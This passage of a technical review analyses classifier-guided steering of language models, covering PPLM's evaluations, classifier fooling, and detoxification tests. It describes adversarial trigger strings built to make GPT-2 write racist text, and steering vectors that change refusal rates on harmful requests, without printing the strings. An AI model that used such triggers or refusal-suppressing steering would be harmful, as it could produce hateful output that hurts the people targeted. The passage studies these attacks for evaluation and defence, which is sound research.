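To measure diversity, Dathathri and colleagues pool all the texts for one attribute and compute the Dist scores that PPLM also uses to filter out repetitive drafts. These scores fall as the pool grows, because common words keep recurring, so they are comparable only between pools of similar size. Generation times are easier to compare. For a 20-token text, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured 16 seconds for PPLM, 8 seconds for their own method and 0.4 seconds for FUDGE. Gehman and colleagues reported a similar time for PPLM, 14 seconds.

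### The need for an independent evaluator

The classifier that steers a text can't also be used to judge whether the steering worked, even if it only ranked finished drafts. Suppose 5% of a model's texts are positive. The classifier recognises 90% of these but also accepts 10% of the others, so it accepts 14% of all texts, and only a third of those are really positive. If the software writes ten drafts and keeps one that the classifier accepts, the success rate will be 78% according to the classifier, but the true rate will be about 25%. Gradient steering makes this problem worse because it pushes texts towards the classifier's errors as well as selecting them.

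Mireshghallah and colleagues scored their texts with both the sentiment classifier that guided their method and a separate one. The guiding classifier found the intended sentiment in 94% to 96% of the texts, depending on their length. The separate classifier found it in 65% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap averaged 28 points. They seem to have applied the same two classifiers to PPLM's texts, which neither classifier had steered, and the gap averaged 14.5 points. About half of the 28 points may therefore be ordinary disagreement between the classifiers, and the rest may come from optimising against one of them.

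An evaluator can also be only partly independent of the steering classifier. Both classifiers in that study were versions of BERT trained on Yelp reviews, so they probably share some errors. A better evaluator has different training data and a different architecture from the steering classifier, and comparing its scores with a sample of human ratings shows whether it can be trusted. In K-Steering's tests on debate styles, a second classifier found large gains that GPT-4o-mini did not, so one automatic evaluator may not be enough.

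### PPLM's four variants

Dathathri and colleagues compared unsteered GPT-2 with three versions of PPLM: ranking only, gradient steps only, and both. In the topic tests, each variant generated three texts for every combination of 20 openings and seven word lists, or 420 texts. In the sentiment tests, each generated three texts for every combination of 15 openings and two sentiments, or 90 texts.

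Nine professional annotators compared texts from two variants side by side, in random order and without knowing which variant produced which text. They chose the text that better matched the target, or answered "both" or "neither". Three annotators rated each pair, and the majority choice was used. The annotators also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | Topic match | Fluency, topics | Sentiment match | Fluency, sentiment | Sentiment match, external classifier | Perplexity, sentiment |
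|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 52.2% | 42.1 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 62.2% | 44.6 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 64.4% | 41.8 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 78.8% | 46.6 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement comes from the gradients. For sentiment, ranking alone does as well as gradients alone, and the two together do far better than either. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this to how common the wanted text already is in the unsteered output, and their detailed results mostly support them:

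| Target | Unsteered | Ranking only | Gradients only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |
| Positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Science | 24.4% | 28.9% | 49.4% | 61.7% |
| Politics | 20.0% | 35.6% | 71.7% | 69.4% |

Negative text and clickbait made up more than a third of the unsteered output. For these targets, gradients alone achieved almost nothing, and ranking was clearly better. Gradients were better for positive text, which was rare in the unsteered output. Ranking is worth trying first when the target is already fairly common, since it needs no backward pass and did not reduce fluency.

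The science result fits less well. About a quarter of the unsteered texts were on topic, so a perfect ranker that kept the best three of every ten would have reached about 71%. The word list reached only 28.9%, probably because its score depends only on the next word. Ranking therefore needs an accurate score for finished texts as well as a common target.

#### The loss of fluency

Sentiment steering with gradients alone lowered the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Perplexity barely changed, going from 42.1 to 41.8, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that steering did no harm. Adding ranking raised the rating to 3.29, probably in part because the ranked variants discard repetitive drafts. Topic steering, which uses fewer and smaller updates, lowered the rating by only 0.21 points.

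#### The external classifier

Dathathri and colleagues also measured sentiment with a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, a different dataset from the one used to train the steering classifier. The full method scored 27 points higher than the unsteered model on this classifier and 54 points higher in human ratings.

The gain is smaller mostly because this classifier has to choose between positive and negative, whereas annotators could answer "neither". On neutral text, the classifier will be right about half the time. If a share s of the texts shows the intended sentiment and the classifier guesses on the rest, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 · s, so its gains will be half as large as the annotators'. That predicts gains of 11, 10 and 27 points for the three variants, and the actual gains were 10, 12 and 27. The two evaluations therefore agree well, but the classifier is a less independent check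 than the annotators. Both it and the classifier used for steering learned from film reviews, so a text that drifts into the style of a review may score well with both.

#### A discrepancy in the topic results

The summary reports 46.9% for topic steering with gradients alone, but the detailed results for the seven topics average 33.8%. For the other three variants, the averages match the summary to within 0.3 points. The errors are probably in the scores for Space (4.7%) and Computers (5.8%). Both are lower than the unsteered model's scores, and both rise to at least 45% when ranking is added. If each number is missing its second digit, the correct average would be between 45.3% and 47.9%, which is consistent with the summary.

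Dathathri and colleagues name computers and space as harder topics to control, which is evidence against this, but Computers had the second-highest score of the seven topics with the full method. Even an average of 33.8% would be more than twice what ranking achieved alone, so the main conclusion holds either way.

### Comparisons with other methods

The same annotators compared the full version of PPLM with three alternatives: CTRL, the larger model trained with control codes; a GPT-2 that its developers had fine-tuned for positivity using human preferences; and weighted decoding, which changes the token probabilities directly.

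| Alternative | Target | Match, alternative | Match, PPLM | Fluency, alternative | Fluency, PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Five topics | 50.0% | 56.0% | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 76.7% | 70.0% | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Positive only | 13.3% | 84.4% | 3.31 | 3.68 |
| Weighted decoding | Seven topics | 35.7% | 47.8% | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 18.9% | 61.1% | 3.67 | 3.75 |

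PPLM's scores vary from row to row. Annotators rated its text as matching the target sentiment 73.7% of the time when they saw it beside text from PPLM's own variants, but 61.1% beside text from weighted decoding. A text's rating therefore depends partly on what it is shown with, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

PPLM and CTRL are practically tied. CTRL generated only one text per opening, so its lead on sentiment amounts to two texts out of 30. The external classifier labeled 96.6% of CTRL's texts with the right sentiment, compared with 78.8% of PPLM's, but Dathathri and colleagues had prompted CTRL with its code for reviews and a star rating, and the classifier was trained on reviews of that kind.

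The detailed results give 26.7% for the fine-tuned GPT-2 instead of 13.3%. The smaller number is half the larger, possibly because it was averaged with a zero for negative sentiment, which the model was never trained to produce. PPLM easily beats the fine-tuned model either way, but the comparison covers only one such model, with one training objective.

Weighted decoding is the most informative comparison because it uses the same GPT-2 and attribute models as PPLM, but without gradients. For topics, it multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11. It did better than PPLM on legal text, scoring 63.3% in a separate comparison against PPLM's 40.6% in the main one. It did worse on most other topics and made the texts more repetitive. The method can't make related words more likely if they aren't on the list.

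For sentiment, weighted decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text including that token. It did no better than the unsteered model's 19.3%. The classifier averages over the whole text, so a single new token probably changes its estimate too little to matter. The result is weak evidence against reweighting in general, since FUDGE trains its classifier on unfinished texts to avoid this problem.

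### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

PPLM's experiments used a model that could only continue text. Current models follow instructions, so the obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the attribute in the prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts on two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them expressing it. The steered model answered ten ordinary requests at 14 steering strengths, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero, so expressing the concept strongly can't make up for gibberish. The researchers chose the best strength on five requests and reported results on the other five,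 so that a strength that happened to suit the first five wouldn't inflate the score.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | Not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
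| Linear classifier's weight vector | 0.940 | 0.098 |

AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The linear classifier detected concepts as well as any other method but was among the worst at steering. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for classification is not the best one for steering.

AxBench doesn't test gradient steering as PPLM or K-Steering performs it. It includes two methods that use gradients, but only to detect concepts. Its closest test steers with a linear classifier's weight vector, which is the direction of that classifier's gradient at the layer where it is applied. The weight vector's low score is therefore evidence against the simplest form of gradient steering, but it doesn't show how well a non-linear classifier, or a gradient passed back through the language model,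 would work.

The benchmark is also a limited measure of steering in general. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that many of the benchmark's concepts are very fine-grained and that its requests weren't designed to test them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark measures side effects only on fluency and instruction following. The benchmark's overall score also leaves out diversity and the computation that steering requires.

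Prompting's lead has narrowed since 2025. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports an activation method that beats prompting on two parts of AxBench, though its answers were noticeably less relevant on the smaller Gemma model. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting is still the strongest method on AxBench, but a new activation method beats it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models.

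### Predicting success from the first tokens

Average scores don't show how much the result depends on the prompt, the concept and the steering strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer is no longer coherent). On 600 answers, its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

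The results exclude cases in which the unsteered model already expressed the concept, because those answers could have succeeded without steering. Between 11% and 23% of the remaining answers were successful, depending on the model and method. These rates include answers from many steering strengths that were too low or too high, so they understate what a well-tuned vector can do. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, and for some it was so narrow that answers went almost directly from under-steered to over-steered.

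Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome without generating the whole answer. They generated six tokens with the steered model, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the activations at several layers. An ensemble of decision trees used these differences to predict the label. For average-difference vectors, the ensemble's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The ensemble correctly identified around nine in ten over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as under-steered.

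This is accurate enough to speed up the search for a good strength. A search that generated full answers for only the most promising strengths, up to 20 per prompt, found a successful one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating 11% as many tokens.

The study tests only fixed vectors, made from average differences or from a linear classifier's weights. The same approach could save even more time with PPLM, where generating each token takes a lot of computation, but several of the predictor's inputs measure alignment with a fixed vector and would need to be replaced.

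### Testing gradients against fixed vectors

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compare the two directly. Their method edits the queries in one attention layer. It scores an activation h by its distance from the average activation cₖ of each class, with P(k | h) proportional to exp(−‖h − cₖ‖²). It then follows the gradient of log P for the target class until the gradient is nearly zero.

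On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.675 | 0.737 |
| Best fixed vector | 0.708 | 0.787 |
| Gradient steering | 0.741 | 0.793 |

Gradient steering beat the best fixed vector by 3.3 points on Qwen but only 0.6 on Llama, and these results have no error bars. Its advantage in side effects is much clearer. It changed the next-token probabilities less than a tenth as much as that vector did, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on the KL divergence.

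With two classes, the gradient of log P has a fixed direction, as it does for a logistic classifier. Here it is the direction of the average-difference vector:

2 · (1 − P(target | h)) · (c_target − c_other)

If the test used just two classes, truthful and untruthful, the gradient moved every text along the same vector, only by different distances, and stopped once the score was high enough. The advantage over fixed vectors would then come from adjusting the steering strength to each text, which doesn't require a gradient.

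## When the steering fools its own classifier

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The usual way to make one is to compute how the classifier's error changes with each part of the input, move the input a short distance in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. PPLM does nearly the same with activations, except that it raises the probability of a label someone wants instead of a wrong label.

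In image generation, a classifier's gradient can either steer a model or help it fool a classifier. Diffusion models create images by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps, and the gradient can guide those steps towards a chosen class. *NatADiff* (2025) uses such guidance to produce images that fool classifiers. Its attacks succeed more often as the guidance gets stronger, and its experiments indicate that adversarial guidance works by the same mechanisms as ordinary guidance.

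### How an update leaves the training data

Researchers train and test an attribute classifier on activations from real text, so they know its accuracy only for activations of that kind. Each steering update moves the activations toward a higher score, even if no real text would produce the resulting activations. If the classifier is wrong about them, the result is a fooling state, in which the activations or text score highly although the attribute is missing or the text is broken.

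This can happen without any single activation looking unusual. Suppose a linear classifier reads 1,024 activations that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Moving each activation by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, in the direction of its weight raises the classifier's raw score by 1,024 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5.12, which takes a text from 50% to 99.4%. But the raw score has a standard deviation of only 0.05 × √1,024 = 1.6 in real text, so it has risen by 3.2 standard deviations, and fewer than one real text in a thousand scores that far above the average.

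A linear classifier's output doesn't reveal this problem. Its probability keeps approaching 1 as the activations move further along its weight vector, so it is most confident about the activations least like its training data. Dathathri and colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned about fooling text.

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, saw steering fool the classifier with text. Their method starts with random token embeddings for a whole passage and adjusts them together for up to 250 rounds, following gradients from a classifier and from the language model's probability of the passage. After each round, it replaces every vector with the nearest embedding of a real token. When they left out this step in preliminary experiments, most of the best-scoring solutions were garbled text.

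They don't report how often this happened. The score included the language model's probability, but the language model is also a neural network trained on real tokens, and it too can be wrong about vectors that don't correspond to any token. PPLM is less exposed to this problem because it chooses a real token at every step, but during its updates it feeds the model an edited history and a blended embedding.

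### The Science series

The clearest example of a fooling state in PPLM comes at the end of the earlier science passages about the potato. For each passage, the table counts only exact matches with the list of 48 science words, so it excludes "scientists" and "researchers".

| Step size | Listed words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | None | Description of a food plant |
| 0.005 | 1 ("energy") | Description of a food plant |
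| 0.01 | 1 ("fact") | Research on health risks |
| 0.02 | 2 | A study of a potato gene |
| 0.03 | 6 | A research team studying plant chemistry |
| 0.04 | 2 | Electrons and chemical bonds |
| 0.05 | "laboratory", then "experiment" repeatedly | Breaks down in the second sentence |
| 0.1 | "lab", then "experiment" repeatedly | Breaks down in the first sentence |

Up to 0.04, the passages become more scientific mostly through words that aren't on the list, such as "study" and "researchers". The one listed word at 0.01 comes from the phrase "In fact". At 0.04 the sentences are still grammatical, but they describe electron spin resonance, a laboratory technique, as a structure inside the potato. Steering may not have caused this error, since the passage at 0.0001 already puts the potato in the carrot family.

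The text breaks down abruptly at a step size of 0.05, but this threshold varies between passages. In two others with the same topic and nearly the same opening, the text had already collapsed into "experiment" or "science" at 0.03.

### Why repetition scores so well

A word list's score is log P, where P is the total probability of its words at the next position. In good scientific prose, the next word is usually something like "the" or "of", so P might be 0.05, which gives a score of −3.0. When the model is about to repeat the listed word "experiment" with a probability of 0.95, the score is −0.05. The score doesn't depend on whether the word has just appeared, so endless repetition can score close to the maximum of zero.

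Dathathri and colleagues wanted a passage to contain a listed word at least once. If each of 60 positions has a 5% chance of holding one, the chance that the passage contains at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. Ordinary scientific prose therefore almost always meets the goal already, but the score at each position can still rise a lot, so the updates continue.

The repetition settles on one word because the gradient mainly favours whichever listed word is already most likely. Once "experiment" has appeared a few times, the original model also gives it a higher probability, since language models tend to continue patterns in the text so far. This weakens PPLM's two safeguards, the KL penalty and the averaging of steered and original probabilities, because both rely on the original model's probabilities, which are now based on the same repetitive text.

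A vocabulary of two words shows the size of the effect. Suppose steering gives "experiment" a probability of 0.9, and the averaging uses an exponent of 0.9:

| Original model's probability of "experiment" | Probability after averaging | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.74 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.002 |

Averaging noticeably lowers the word's probability before the repetition starts, but has almost no effect once the original model also assigns the word a high probability. The penalty is then 35 times smaller.

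### Stopping the updates early

One comparison by Dathathri and colleagues shows where stopping the updates after 20 tokens helps. At a step size of 0.03, the passages with and without early stopping are identical up to the words "A potato chip experiment, or". The passage with continued updates then repeats "experiment" to the end, while the one with early stopping goes on to explain what a "chip experiment" measures.

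Stopping the updates at token 20 can't help if the repetition starts sooner. At 0.1, "experiment" begins to repeat at about the ninth word, so the model would have to continue a text that is already broken. The limit was also chosen for short passages, and a long text might drift off topic after the updates end.

### Imprecise classifiers and wrong definitions

The word list has no learned parameters, so more training data couldn't have prevented the repetition. A trained classifier is fooled more badly when the steering direction is imprecise, because much of the steering then changes irrelevant features.

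Suppose a language model's activations can move 3 units before the text breaks down. If a classifier's direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the true one, like the classifier trained on 100 texts per class in the earlier example, steering the full 3 units along it moves the attribute by 1.2 units. With a cosine of 0.98, the attribute moves by 2.9. Each classifier's own score rises as if the attribute had moved all 3 units, so the weaker classifier's score overstates the change more. A user who sees the weak result and increases the steering strength will break the text.

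*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) adapts PPLM-style steering to write new adversarial examples for training other classifiers. The steering classifier has to keep each example true to its label, but these examples are hard to label even for much larger models. A simple classifier such as a linear layer may be no use here, because it is likely to mislabel the examples and its gradient then can't guide the text towards the right label. This argument is based on the difficulty of the examples, not on a measurement of how classifier accuracy affects steering.

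More data of the same kind makes a direction more precise, but it doesn't correct labels that capture the wrong concept. If annotators label every comment that contains a swear word as toxic, a large enough dataset will produce a precise detector of swearing. Steering with it will remove swear words but leave polite insults. Neither the split-half check nor an evaluator trained on the same labels will reveal this error. Someone has to read the texts with the intended definition in mind to find it, and human readers do disagree with toxicity scores.

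### Directions in which the language model is too sensitive

Steering can also go wrong because of how the language model responds to a change. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied this with steering vectors in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, but didn't test classifier gradients.

Azizi and colleagues made each vector by averaging the difference in activations between the two texts in each of 20 pairs, then measured how the model's behaviour curves as the vector changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the slope changes in each direction. In a sharp (high-curvature) direction, a tiny change to the vector can have a large effect on the output. They estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts per test.

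The experiments covered three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), three layers per model and four behaviours (positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests), for 36 conditions in total. Steering with only the part of the vector that lay along the sharp directions reversed the behaviour in all 36. Between 53% and 100% of inputs moved away from the intended behaviour, judging by the probabilities of the first generated token.

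Random directions also sent 60% to 86% of inputs the wrong way in most conditions, which weakens that result. Only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions are above 86%. The test's formula may explain the high rates for random directions. It measures the difference between the probabilities of a target token and an opposite token, but doesn't subtract the same difference for the unsteered model. An input may therefore count as reversed when the model already favored the opposite token before steering.

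Tests on longer passages give stronger evidence. Steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the behaviour in 18 of 19 tests on sentiment and disagreement, and at high strength it made most answers to harmful requests incoherent. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, but removing it improved the vector in all 25 tests. In Qwen, the ordinary refusal vector lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%.

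A gradient could lie much more along sharp directions than an average difference does. For example, the loss ½(100a² + b²) is sharp in a but not in b. At a = 0.1 and b = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along a, even though nearly all of the distance to the minimum lies along b. A step size of 1 takes b exactly to its minimum but moves a from 0.1 to −9.9, which raises the loss from 1 to about 4,900. This might help explain why gradient steering has a narrow range of useful step sizes. Testing this explanation would require measuring how much of PPLM's gradient lies along the sharp directions of a real model.

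### Fluency penalties and smaller steps

PPLM's safeguards evidently don't keep the steering from fooling the classifier by themselves. Dathathri and colleagues changed only the step size in the Science series, so the KL penalty and the averaging were active when the text broke down. A heavier penalty would restrain useful changes along with harmful ones, and it wouldn't correct a reference model that already assigns a higher probability to the repeated word.

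Kumar and colleagues limit the pressure from the classifier instead. They set a target, such as a toxicity probability below 0.1, and give the classifier a weight λ that changes during the search:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (toxicity − 0.1))

With α = 1, a toxicity of 0.4 raises the weight by 0.3 in each round, and a toxicity of 0.05 lowers it by 0.05. Once the text has met the target for long enough, the weight falls to zero and only the language model's probability guides the search. The search then stops pushing a score from 95% to 99.9%, where gains are likely to come from the classifier's errors. But this method can't correct a text that meets the target only because it fools the classifier.

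Researchers have also tried replacing the usual classifier with a generative one, which compares how probable a passage is under language models trained on each class. Its score depends on the probability of every word in the passage, so a few misleading features may have less influence.

Smaller steps solve a different problem, which is that steering fails when the steps are too large. Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering with several steps on one pair of debate styles. Two steps of 2.6 or 3 gave the best results, and with larger steps the score soon fell to zero.

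Small steps prevent overshooting, but the gradient still leads to states that fool the classifier if those states score highest. Attackers also take many small steps, because this finds a classifier's errors more reliably than one large step. The total distance steered therefore also needs a limit, and an independent evaluator has to set it.

### Strength that depends on the context

A fixed strength can be too low for one text and too high for the next. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed steering vector d and compute its strength from the current activations h:

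h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) · d

The vector c has one entry for each activation and one for a constant. If c were (0.5, −1, 2), activations of (2, 1) would give a strength of 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and activations of (0, 2) would give −2 + 2 = 0, so the method would not steer the second text. Hsu and colleagues, who call the method CLAS, learn c for each layer from ten prompts with example answers and keep the language model's weights fixed.

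They tested it on 11 tasks and four models. Compared with the best fixed strength for the same steering vectors, it raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.4% to 88.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. The gains varied greatly between tasks. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 93.8% on avoiding repetition but only from 86.0% to 87.5% on positive sentiment, and it fell by about 5 points on writing in a pompous style. With 50 test prompts per task and model, the small differences may be due to chance.

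Some of the improvement probably comes from the example answers rather than from better control of the strength. On Qwen, CLAS reached 72.4% with random steering vectors, compared with 65.1% for trained vectors at a fixed strength. On the other three models, CLAS with random vectors did worse than trained vectors at a fixed strength. Another method, which adjusted only when to apply the vector, did about as well as a fixed strength.

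CLAS gets its strength from imitating example answers, not from pursuing a classifier's score, so it didn't test classifier fooling. This difference may be its main lesson for gradient steering, where the classifier both sets the direction and measures progress. PPLM could at least leave the gradient unscaled, so that its steps shrink as the classifier becomes confident.

### Classifiers trained to resist attack

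A more direct remedy is to train a classifier on inputs that fool it. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) did this for images. They added noise to each training image, as in the diffusion process, and used the classifier's gradient to alter it until the classifier mislabeled it. They then trained the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

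Ordinary training gives little control over a classifier's gradients. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that these gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's accuracy. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1,000h) to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. A linear classifier can't include such a term, so this problem applies to neural networks like the one in K-Steering.

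Linear classifiers can benefit in another way. In the earlier example with one noisy and one precise dimension, an ordinary classifier relied almost entirely on the precise one. The table compares it with the linear classifier that is most accurate when an attacker may move each point by up to 0.5:

| | Ordinary classifier | Attack-resistant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 99.5% | 71.6% |
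| Accuracy under attack | 0.9% | 61.2% |
| Cosine with the line joining the centres | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The attack-resistant classifier is much less accurate on ordinary data, but its direction is far closer to the real difference between the classes.

In the image experiments, guidance from the robust classifier improved the FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 2.97 to 2.85. Without any guidance it was 5.91, so most of the improvement came from guidance itself. The images also became slightly less varied. Human raters clearly preferred the robust classifier's images when comparing pairs made with the same class and random seed.

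No published work appears to have tested this remedy for steering text, and Kawar and colleagues studied only diffusion models. A text version could alter the activations of labelled texts in the same way during training. The hard part would be choosing how far to move the activations, since a large enough change could alter their meaning and make the original label wrong.

### Signs of fooling

To detect fooling, one can generate texts from the same openings and random seeds at increasing steering strengths, starting from zero, and score them with both the steering classifier and an independent evaluator. Fooling is clearest when the steering classifier's score keeps rising while the evaluator's score stays flat or falls. An evaluator that resembles the steering classifier may not reveal the problem. Kawar and colleagues mention a similar concern that image guidance may improve FID by acting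 as an attack on the classifier used to compute it, without making the images look better.

Repetition is easy to measure with the Dist scores that PPLM uses as a filter. A passage of ten different words followed by "experiment" 50 times has a mean score of 0.18, far below the 0.85 threshold for topics. But a passage of 50 different words followed by "experiment" ten times scores exactly 0.85 and passes. Checking the last part of each passage separately would catch such cases.

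Falling fluency is harder to detect automatically, because repetition lowers perplexity. If the first ten words of the repetitive passage have a perplexity of 40 and each repeated word has a probability of 0.95, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 2, much lower than that of ordinary prose. A sudden drop in perplexity is therefore as suspicious as a rise, and people should read a sample of texts at every strength. The highest usable strength is the last one at which the independent score still improves and the texts remain readable. If the attribute is too weak at that strength, ranking several drafts or improving the classifier is more promising than taking larger steps.

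## Steering against prompts that invite toxic text

Four studies published between 2019 and 2022 measured how well PPLM steers a model away from toxic text when the prompt makes such text likely. PPLM removed nearly all of the toxic text in one study and hardly any in another. All four studies used models that only continue text, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, so the percentages they reported don't carry over to current assistants, which developers train to decline requests for toxic text.

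### PPLM's detoxification test

Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 medium away from toxicity by following a toxicity classifier's gradient downwards. They tested this on 13 prompts. Three were plain words for ethnic or religious groups, and the other ten were triggers, short strings of near-nonsense optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. The researchers generated the triggers with code from an attack that Wallace and colleagues had published in 2019. GPT-2 wrote 50 passages per prompt with steering and 50 without, and four volunteers labelled each passage as toxic or not.

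| Opening | Toxic without steering | Toxic with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ten triggers together | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Each of the ten triggers produced toxic text at least 48% of the time without steering and at most 12% of the time with it, a difference far too large to be chance.

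None of the changes for the plain openings is statistically significant. With 50 passages each with and without steering, steering would have had to cut five toxic passages to one or none to pass the usual 5% threshold. Across all three openings, 15 of 150 passages were toxic without steering and 10 of 150 with it, a difference that chance could also produce. The published p-value for the third opening, 0.36, seems to come from testing whether steering raised toxicity. Testing whether steering reduced it gives 0.64.

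The researchers don't report whether the volunteers knew which passages came from the steered model, or how fluent these passages were. The missing fluency data matters more because the detoxification runs used no ranking and no filter for repetition, so a gibberish passage would have stayed in the sample and counted as a success.

### Why the triggers are only a fixed attack

Wallace and colleagues designed the triggers to attack GPT-2 without steering. PPLM changes the keys and values that the model computes from the trigger, so this test used the triggers under conditions they were not designed for. A nonsense string that depends on the details of one model's computation may stop working after almost any sizeable change to that computation.

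To test this, one could edit the history by the same distance in a random direction, or towards an unrelated topic, and count the toxic passages again. If the triggers failed under those edits as well, the toxicity classifier would explain little of the effect. Dathathri and colleagues don't report such a control. Their figures suggest that steering removed the triggers' effect completely, since 4.6% of the steered model's passages were toxic after a trigger and 6.7% after a plain opening, a difference well within chance. But either the classifier's gradient or the disturbance alone could have produced this result.

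The test therefore shows resistance to a fixed attack. An attacker who knew about the steering could search for prompts that work despite it, but the test did not include such an attack.

### Prompts from ordinary web pages

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from existing web text instead of optimising them. They split 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit in half and used the first half of each as a prompt. They scored all the text for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier that defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. About 22,000 of the prompts themselves scored at least 0.5.

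The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 small | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

PPLM has the lowest toxicity figures, but it generated only 10 continuations per prompt, fewer than the other methods, and the chance of at least one toxic text can only rise with more continuations. The appendix contains no correction for this.

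The published figure does limit what the result for 25 continuations could have been. For a given prompt, let s be the chance that ten continuations are all non-toxic. The average of s over the toxic prompts is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Since 25 is two and a half times 10, the chance that 25 continuations are all non-toxic is s^2.5. If every prompt were equally risky, the figure for 25 would be

1 − 0.51^2.5 = 0.81

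At the other extreme, 49% of the prompts might always yield a toxic text within ten attempts and the rest never do so. The figure would then stay at 0.49 however many more attempts were made. Every mixture of easier and harder prompts falls between these extremes. For example, if a single continuation had a 20% chance of being toxic for half of the prompts and a 0.9% chance for the other half, the figure would be 0.49 for ten attempts and 0.60 for 25.

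For non-toxic prompts, the same calculation turns 0.17 into a range from 0.17 to 0.37. Further training on non-toxic text scored 0.59 and 0.23, which fall inside the two ranges, so PPLM may have done better or worse than that method.

The comparison with plain GPT-2 needs another adjustment, because PPLM steered GPT-2 medium and the baseline was GPT-2 small. Without steering, GPT-2 medium scored 0.85 on toxic prompts with 25 continuations. With ten, its score would be between 0.53 and 0.85, so PPLM's 0.49 is an improvement of at least 0.04. However, an improvement that small could also come from a difference in sampling, since PPLM sampled from the ten most likely tokens, while the baseline sampled from the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of 90%.

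Perspective's scores are sometimes wrong. The researchers read 100 texts written by GPT-2 and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for 100 web documents written by humans. They also measured the perplexity of most of their detoxified models to check that the language hadn't become worse, but they report no perplexity for PPLM.

### A larger model and a stronger filter

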